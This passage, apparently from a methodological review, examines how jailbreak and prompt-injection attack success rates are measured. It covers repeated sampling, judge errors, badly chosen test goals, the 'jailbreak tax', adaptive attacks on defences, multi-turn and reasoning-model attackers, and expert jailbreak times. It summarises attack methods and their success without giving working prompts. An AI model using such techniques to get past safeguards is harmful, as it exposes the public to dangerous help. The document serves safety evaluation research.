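The studies of GPT-3.5 also give a clear sign of how much judging can matter. Shen and colleagues found that the November snapshot answered 41.6% of the 390 plain questions on an average attempt. Takemoto asked the same snapshot each question 25 times, counted a question as answered if any attempt succeeded, and got only 34.4%. More attempts cannot lower a rate counted this way, so the two studies must have judged the replies differently or used different settings. Treating the two figures as results from before and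 after an update would suggest a safety improvement, even though the model was the same.

It is harder to tell whether a provider trained the model on old prompts or added them to a filter, because both make familiar text fail. Data from Shen and colleagues weakly suggest that publicity played a part. Prompts from the major and smaller families worked about equally well in March, but by November the success rate of the smaller families had fallen slightly less. Three of the 129 prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time, while none of the 55 from major families reached 50%. However, all of these prompts were public, and those from major families may simply have been easier to recognise.

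Publishing a prompt set lets other researchers repeat a test, but it also gives providers the exact text to block or train on. Withholding the prompts, as Deng and colleagues did with their best ones, prevents both. A tester could instead publish a random half of the prompts and keep the rest private. If success rates later fell equally for both halves, publication would be an unlikely cause. If only the published half stopped working, the provider would probably have blocked or trained on those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The private half would stay useful only until the provider learned it from the tests, since every prompt sent to a commercial chatbot passes through the provider's systems.

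## What an attack success rate measures

Suppose a new attack generator succeeds on 65 of 100 goals and an older one on 40. The new generator's developers will usually want to claim more than these counts, perhaps that it is the better attack or that the target is unsafe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use such results to predict what will happen to other patients, and the paper argues that an attack success rate is likewise an estimate of a probability that extends beyond the test.

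### The probability behind the rate

The goals, the success criterion and the attacker's conditions define the probability that an attack success rate measures. The goals are a population of prohibited requests, such as everything people might ask about making weapons. The success criterion specifies which replies count as successes. The conditions include the attacker's access, knowledge and query budget.

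Let g be a goal drawn at random from the population and r the reply that the attack obtains. The true success rate is

a = Pr[s(g, r) = 1],

where s is 1 if the reply really meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A tester cannot observe a directly, because any test uses a limited list of goals and an imperfect judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the probabilities the rates estimate must be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its own probability. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

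Even an accurate measurement can be useless. The researchers imagine a tester who counts a reply as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Software could apply that rule without error, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

Larger samples don't solve these problems. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calculated that its 313 test goals were enough to estimate an average score to within 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. More goals would narrow that range but not correct a judge's bias.

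A comparison can be fair without identical procedures. To compare how a chatbot handles toxic speech in English and in French, a tester needs different prompts for each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

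1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01, the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

In the 2023 paper *Catastrophic jailbreak of open-source LLMs via exploiting generation*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues sampled eight replies to each request from Llama 2 13B Chat under each of 49 randomness settings, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. This method succeeded on 89% of requests. For GCG, the gradient-based generator, the researchers ran 500 steps and judged one reply to the final prompt, which gave a success rate of 31%. They concluded that their method was more effective.

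Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two rates estimate different probabilities. The 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 0.31 is the chance that a single reply does. If every goal were equally easy, a success rate of 0.56% per reply would produce 0.89 over 392 replies. This does not show that GCG is the better attack, because it was not tested with the same number of attempts. The researchers suggest testing 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produces during its search and counting a success if any of them works.

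Some requests are easier than others, which affects how much repetition helps. Two chatbots could each fulfil 20% of requests on a single attempt. If chatbot A always fulfils the same 20 of 100 requests and never fulfils the rest, its rate is still 20% after 49 attempts at each. If chatbot B has a 20% chance of fulfilling any request on each attempt, 49 attempts at each will succeed at least once on more than 99.9% of requests.

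Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme case of this in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 0.2 except under the most random settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose with randomness. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small value on others, and those small chances added up over 49 replies.

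A tester therefore cannot calculate the rate for many attempts from the average rate for one, because using the average in the formula gives only an upper limit. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method called SABER, which uses a standard statistical curve to model the spread of success chances and can predict the rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 samples. Such predictions are hardest for goals that attempts rarely achieve. If an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 100 attempts will produce no successes about 90% of the time, but 1,000 will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

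Repeating a plain request can work about as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of attacks and sampled 50 replies to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B Chat, with the model's randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. In the original comparison, the best attack on that model, LAA, reached 88%, and most others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap between resampling and LAA is not reliable. The test also required control of the randomness setting, which most chat products do not offer. Still, a generator that gets 50 attempts per goal should have to beat 50 plain repetitions before anyone credits its method.

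Papers can use the same name for different metrics. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack variant works, but the GPTFuzzer paper uses it for the success rate of the single best prompt template. If one template works on only half the goals and another works on only the other half, "Top-1" is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave the definition unclear and omit the calculation from their published code. Readers can rarely resolve such problems without detailed logs, as the mismatched denominators in the MasterKey study show.

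### Errors by the judge

Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that a judge catches. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it miscounts as successes. Real successes make up a fraction a of all replies, so the ones the judge catches make up TPR × a. Failures make up 1 − a, and the judge wrongly adds FPR × (1 − a). On average, the tester will report

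expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two chatbots have the same true rate of 0.5. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on chatbot A's replies, and 0.90 and 0.30 on chatbot B's. For 100 replies from each, the results are:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
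| Failures the judge miscounts | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Chatbot B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it is 80% for both. A tester who knew the error rates could rearrange the formula:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

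This gives 0.5 for both chatbots. But the tester would need people to label a sample of replies for each target and each attack, because error rates measured on one may not apply to another.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the measured attack success rate would be about 12% for a chatbot whose true rate is 2%, and 10% for one whose true rate is zero. Repeated attempts add to the problem. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of counting each useless reply as a success, there is a 64% chance of at least one false success among 50 useless replies.

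Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from LAA's developers, who tried two judges on the same attack. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) similarly concludes, from tests on small models, that a reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes a judging method that splits the verdict into simpler tasks and accepts more missed successes in order to avoid false ones, so the resulting rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

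*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) claims that automated judges do only slightly better than chance on replies to attacks. Schwinn and colleagues ran five methods, including GCG, PAIR and plain requests, on four open models, then compared four judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 replies. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used test set, was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests. The judges sometimes made the same mistake almost unanimously, so agreement between them did not guarantee accuracy.

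Those results apply to difficult cases, not all replies. To save money, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only replies that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also meant the researchers couldn't tell how many real successes StrongREJECT had missed.

The same data suggest that StrongREJECT produced many false positives. According to the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the successes it flagged harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% were real. The paper gives the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises.

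False positives by the judge could inflate the success rate of Best-of-N more than that of any other attack in the study. Best-of-N samples replies to many slightly altered versions of a request, here up to 10,000 per goal. In the paper's main example, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged successes that were real. Schwinn and colleagues advise testers to collect several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply had an independent 22% chance of being a real success, ten would include at least one real success 92% of the time.

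*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results. Mu, an independent researcher, tested six judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. The best judge, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each one. It was right 92.3% of the time on a set of 400 replies that included refusals, and 95.2% on a set of 330 that did not. The HarmBench classifier, which did badly in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, was right on 88.3% of the 400. Both studies can be correct, because Mu's sets were not limited to replies that another judge had flagged.

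A judge can have high accuracy and still count many failed attacks as successes. The JailbreakBench benchmark's judge was right on 85.5% of the 330 replies, but a judge that rejected every reply would have been right on 78%, because only 73 were real successes. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged 85 replies, of which 55 were real successes and 30 were not, and missed another 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so the success rate calculated from its verdicts would have been 26%, close to the true 22%. But anyone who used the flagged replies as examples of dangerous ones would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

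Mu took the two labelled sets from the developers of JADES and of a rival judge, JailMeter, who may have built their own ideas of success into the labels. JADES came first on both sets, so favouritism is a less likely explanation for its lead. Mu also ran five of the six judges on the same language model, so the results compare methods of judging and may not match how the judges perform as released.

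### Goals that do not belong in the test

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break providers' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. They reported that jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked best on political activities, succeeding more than 80% of the time, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy probably in force at the time. They found that one request would clearly break the policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

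Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something but didn't give it enough detail to do it. One asked about producing campaign materials for different demographic groups but never said the campaign was political, and Llama 3 assumed it was about marketing. Other people might classify the borderline cases differently, but any count of successes on these ten requests is weak evidence of how well a model resists political misuse.

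The effect on the rate is easy to calculate. If a share h of the goals is harmless and the chatbot always answers them, the tester will report

h + (1 − h)a,

where a is now the true rate on the goals that belong in the test. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the reported rate is 37%. A second chatbot with the same true rate that refused half of the harmless requests would score 22%. It would look much safer, although the only difference would be its over-refusal.

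A test goal can become obsolete when a developer changes its usage policy. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that newer models still answered some plain requests from JailbreakBench, possibly because updated policies no longer prohibited them. Souly and colleagues give the example of OpenAI lifting its ban on military uses of its models. A test that still included a military goal after such a change could count permitted help as a jailbreak.

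Souly and colleagues found other faults in existing lists of test requests. In AdvBench, a common set of 520 requests, 24 asked for bomb-making instructions, so success on that subject counted many times. One MasterKey request asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should never have learned. A strict judge would count every reply as a failure, while a lenient one might count a confident, made-up answer as a success.

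To avoid these problems, Souly and colleagues chose 313 requests that leading models refused and for which someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This made the replies easier to check and safer to publish, but it also means a successful jailbreak would give an attacker little that a web search could not. A test of whether jailbroken chatbots provide new and dangerous abilities would need harder requests, and the replies would also be harder to judge.

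Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness, because test designers rarely check that the goals are equally difficult. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may mean only that the adult-content requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison reasonable if both sets represent what users ask, since the rates then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in ordinary use.

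### Whether a success gives usable help

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still receive vague or wrong instructions. StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built in 2024, therefore scores the quality of each reply:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, a language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 5 for convincingness and 3 for specificity would score 0.75.

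To check the scores, the researchers paid five people to rate replies to 60 requests, disguised with 17 jailbreaks. The replies came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. The median of the five ratings gave 1,361 labelled replies for comparison with nine automated judges, including the following:

| Judge | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | Agreement with people on the ranking of jailbreaks |
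|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with written criteria | +0.012 | 0.846 |

A positive error means the judge overestimated harm. The last column, which covers only GPT-3.5, would be 1 if the judge and the people ranked the jailbreaks in the same order and −1 if the orders were reversed. Searching for refusal phrases therefore exaggerated success and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order.

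Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to prohibited requests for Dolphin, a model that rarely refuses, and to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers in both tests. But the researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases, a method they had found unreliable. An attack that makes a model produce nonsense would count as both avoiding refusals and lowering quality, so part of the relationship may come from the measurement.

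The models were vulnerable even though the jailbreaks' average scores were low. The best single jailbreak scored about 0.74 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks and kept the best reply to each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on each model.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided having to judge dangerous answers by using questions with known answers. They instructed or further trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then tried to jailbreak the models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own safeguards. As a control, they used versions about subjects such as unicorns to check that unusual wording alone was not causing mistakes.

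They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that a model loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

The jailbroken model's accuracy counts only the questions it answered, so refusals do not affect it. Across eight types of attack, the tax, or share of accuracy lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. PAIR caused one of the largest losses, reducing Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from 94% to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

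Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and how much it reduces the accuracy of the model's answers. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put a less useful attack first. For example, an attack that gets answers to 99% of questions, with 10% of those answers correct, provides about 10 correct answers per 100 questions, while one that gets answers to only 20% of questions, with 80% of those answers correct, provides 16.

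A large tax can appear even when the model is no less capable, because PAIR rewrites the request and the model may correctly answer a changed question. The researchers also tested a version of PAIR with instructions to leave the original question alone, but the attacker model may not always follow them.

Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger models about as much as that of smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

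The difference may come from the attacks. Zhu and colleagues used fixed transformations that required no language model, and did not use systems such as PAIR, which had caused some of the greatest losses in the earlier study. Nineteen of the transformations encoded the text, which more capable models were better at decoding. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the most accurate result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might.

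The tax remained, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. But an automated attack optimised against deployed filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the biology questions by only 2%.

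Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of ability in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to release. They tested one family of models on harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. The advice is still sound, because a developer would need to show that every practical attack greatly reduces the model's ability, and Zhu and colleagues found one that does not. Success rates that ignore quality may also understate the difference between models. If two models each answer half of all jailbroken requests, the more capable one will probably give attackers more usable help.

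### When one failure is enough

Once a chatbot has given someone working instructions for a nerve agent, a security engineer might argue that the attack's exact success rate doesn't matter. One such answer could cause a disaster, whether the attack works 60% of the time or once in 10,000 attempts. The engineer would be right to start fixing the safeguard without waiting for a better estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to rates used for comparison and exempt red teaming that looks for an "existence proof". One confirmed success can disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, give engineers a case to study and fix, or reveal a kind of harm nobody had thought to test for.

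These uses still require a real failure, so someone has to check that the chatbot should have refused and, if the claim is about danger to the public, that the answer would help an attacker. A judge's verdict alone is weak evidence, especially after thousands of attempts, any of which it could have misjudged.

A single successful jailbreak does not show that one chatbot is safer than another, because both may fail at least once. A lack of successes does not prove safety either. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3% per attempt, because a rate that high would produce no successes in 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 392 attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

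## How automated attacks compare with skilled human attackers

A chatbot that withstands an attack generator may still fail against a determined person. A program can keep trying after refusals for longer than anyone, but many generators use the same method against every safeguard, while a person can work out what a particular filter detects and plan around it. Knowledge of the subject matters most once the chatbot answers, because a chemist can spot a wrong step and ask about it, while a generator depends on what its attacker model and judge have learned.

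### Attacks fitted to a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with fixed prompt sets or with general-purpose generators on small budgets. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it and tuned that method to the defence. The methods were gradient search, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition for human attackers. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

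Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, which hides the attack in material that an assistant reads. Of the two, RPO adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known attacks, and Circuit Breakers trains the model further on examples of attacks. The reward-trained attacker succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

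The most detailed results come from AgentDojo, a prompt injection test in which the assistant can take actions such as sending email. The fixed attack was a single well-known template, and the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
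| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a tester who used only that template could not have told a useful defence from a useless one. With the search, PromptGuard made no difference on that model, while Spotlighting cut the success rate by 28 points.

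The gap between the fixed attack and the search reflects both adaptation and persistence. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence to adapt to, the search still raised success from 0% to 75%. A separate experiment with MELON comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing the defence. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags an attack if the same action appears in both runs. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached 76% without information about MELON and 95% with full details of how it worked, so trial and error accounted for most of its success.

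Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of how much computing it took. They also gave the search each filter's confidence score, which users of a commercial chatbot normally do not see. The results are good evidence that these defences fail against a well-equipped attacker, but they may overstate how often an outsider with an ordinary account would succeed.

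### People and programs on the same tasks

In image recognition, researchers found that algorithms needing little computation broke defences far more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues argue that against language models, expert humans still routinely outperform automated attacks. Their competition drew more than 500 participants and offered a first prize of $8,000. Each scenario combined a prompt injection task with a particular model and defence, and 29 of the scenarios were also used in the automated search.

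At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison sets a crowd against a single run of a program. Suppose each participant had only a 2% chance of solving a scenario, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 200 people would solve it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The search might also have done much better with several runs, because its results varied widely from run to run.

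Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, six points more than the search, but that lead amounts to about two scenarios and could easily be chance. The other two did worse than the search. Participants also chose how much effort to put into each scenario, and the organisers did not tell them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The competition therefore shows that a large, motivated crowd can find failures that one run of a search misses, but not that a typical expert would beat the search.

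Dividing successes by submissions is a poor way to compare defences in such a competition. In 17 of 30 pairings of a model with a defence, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. So many defences are unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people may have entered the challenges with and without the defence, or practice on one may have helped with the other. Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners and people who resubmit the same prompt many times can dominate these averages.

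The 29 scenarios also don't test the attacker's knowledge of the subject. Software can usually check whether an assistant sent a forbidden email, and the attacker needs no expertise to recognise success. A page of chemistry produced by a jailbreak is much harder to assess.

### Single prompts and conversations

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, ask for part of it or change the subject for a while. A test that sends one prompt and records one reply doesn't measure this persistence. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests by the technology company Cisco on 15 closed models. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts. It also ran multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies, for a total of 6,986 across all the models.

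| Model | Success with single prompts | Success with multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning, which has the model work through a problem before it replies, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

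All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. An attacker with several turns can always stop after one, so multi-turn attacks cannot be weaker than single prompts if the attacker has the same material. The Amazon results must therefore reflect differences between the two tests, which used separate sets of attacks. These differences may also explain part of the increase for the other models. A cleaner comparison would give the same attacker the same goals, first with one turn and then with ten.

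The multi-turn success rates are per attack, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Conley and Chang used the success labels in Cisco's data without rechecking them. The tests covered models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, so they do not measure how deployed chatbots perform.

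In its summary of the report, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, and says that the findings inform the AI security products it sells, such as Cisco AI Defense. The company benefits if customers believe that no model is safe on its own, although that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

Later coverage made the results sound more specific than they were. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline adds that success rates "hit 88%". That figure matches the highest overall rate in the May report, which was for Grok 4.1 Fast across all subjects, not biological weapons alone.

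### Reasoning models as attackers

Human attackers can hold only a limited number of conversations because each one takes time. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used four reasoning models as attackers instead: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received one set of instructions and a prohibited goal, then held a ten-turn conversation with a target model without further human help. The study covered nine target models and 70 goals in seven categories, including cybercrime, drugs and weapons.

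GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the reply scored 5, which meant its guidance was detailed enough for a layperson to follow. By this standard, the overall attack success rate was 97.14%.

That figure is the share of goals, 68 of 70, on which at least one attacker succeeded against at least one target. Each goal had 4 × 9 = 36 conversations in which to succeed. The rate for every individual target was lower:

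| Target | Goals on which at least one attacker succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), since updated to cover work from 2026, repeats the 97.14% as an overall success rate without explaining how the researchers counted successes. Readers could easily mistake it for the chance of breaking a typical chatbot, but it is higher than the rate for any of the nine.

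Results varied almost as much by attacker as by target. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% of the goals on at least one target, while Qwen3 reached only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop once it had an answer, sometimes because its own safety training made it withdraw, whereas Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. How safe a target appears can therefore depend heavily on which model the tester uses as the attacker.

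The researchers also sent each request to the targets directly and got very little harmful content. DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, gave maximum-score replies to 4.28% of these plain requests. But it replied only once to each, whereas in the main test it replied 40 times per goal, ten times to each of four attackers. At 4.28% per try, 40 plain requests per goal could succeed at least once on up to 83% of goals, though the real figure would probably be much lower. Measuring how much the attackers' persuasion added would require a test with that many plain requests.

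The judging has weaknesses too. Agreement between the judges was only moderate by one of the two measures the researchers used. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge, and Grok 3 was a target and a judge.

The experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues supports the claim that someone who already has good instructions can leave the rest of a jailbreak to a reasoning model. This is narrower than their conclusion that jailbreaking no longer requires technical expertise. The researchers wrote the instructions and improved them through extensive testing. The attacking models mostly used tactics from the instructions and showed little creativity. Anyone who obtains the finished instructions can benefit from the skill that went into them. A novice without them might do much worse, but the study did not test this.

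The experiment also does not show that a novice would get working instructions for the harmful act. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some of the answers but could not confirm that all were accurate. An answer that a layperson finds easy to follow can still be wrong, and laypeople are the least able to spot the errors.

### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own specialists attack the safeguards of leading models and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the specialists found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably drew out prohibited information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

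The report compares two unnamed models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Attack | Already public | New |
| Success rate | 98% | 89% |

The expert time needed to find an attack rose about fortyfold, even though both attacks worked on nearly every request. Success rates do not measure the effort of finding an attack, which is much of what protects a chatbot from people with limited skill or patience. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

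The time experts need to find a jailbreak also shows that protection varies by subject and by provider. On one model, experts took five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes to find one for another kind of prohibited request. On two recent models from different providers, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 30 minutes on one and five hours on the other. Testing an automated generator only on the best-defended subject would make the rest of the service look better protected than it is.

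Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about these results (Davies, 2025), he explains that the team already knew the public attack it used on the earlier model. Inventing attacks therefore took up a great deal of the seven hours but almost none of the ten minutes. If nobody had published that attack, the earlier model might have lasted much longer, and the increase would have looked smaller.

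A team that has spent seven hours on a new attack can try the same approach on the next model in minutes, so a short jailbreak time may reflect the team's experience more than the model's weakness. Davies reports that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defences have improved. If experts have improved since last year, an unchanged jailbreak time would mean that the safeguards have improved too.

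Another problem is chance. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of work, with an average search time of m hours. The probability that a search lasts longer than t hours is then

e^(−t/m).

A single search that took seven hours would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an average search time anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 270. Timing several experts working separately would narrow this range, but few people have the skill, and those who worked on earlier versions already have experience with the system. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the institute has good reason to keep its new attacks private.

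Expert time measures how long a skilled attacker takes to make a model comply. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A malicious person may be good at jailbreaking or know enough biology to use the answers, but not both. The time that matters for public safety is how long one person or group would need to jailbreak the model and use what it provides.

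According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This is evidence that automated attacks can work on even the hardest targets, although people had to invent the technique first.

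### The case for each

The main advantages of automated attacks are scale and repetition. If an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak one well-defended model on one subject, a provider cannot have experts test every subject and language after every update. A generator can run overnight on hundreds of goals and run again the next week with the same settings. It also carries nothing over from earlier runs unless its operators save it, whereas an expert remembers past attacks. This makes a generator better suited to detecting whether a particular update weakened a safeguard.

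The argument for human attackers is that a generator searches only where its designers set it to search and counts only the successes its automated judge can detect. The search by Nasr and colleagues tried many languages, formats and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. Attacks can also fool the automated judges that score them, so the researchers checked successes by hand. Software also scored the entries in the human competition, but it sometimes failed and people had to rule on appeals. Amazon's researchers had an exchange with Fable 5 that looked like ordinary programming work. A generator built to count openly harmful replies might have produced the same exchange and discarded it as harmless.

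A generator's verified success is good evidence that a determined person could also succeed, because that person could run the same program. Its failure is much weaker evidence that people would fail. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted the reasoning models on 68 of 70 goals, but those models had ten turns, one set of instructions and no knowledge of Claude's particular safeguards. An expert with a free afternoon could have taken more turns, changed tactics and learned about the safeguards.

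## What each red-teaming claim requires of an automated test

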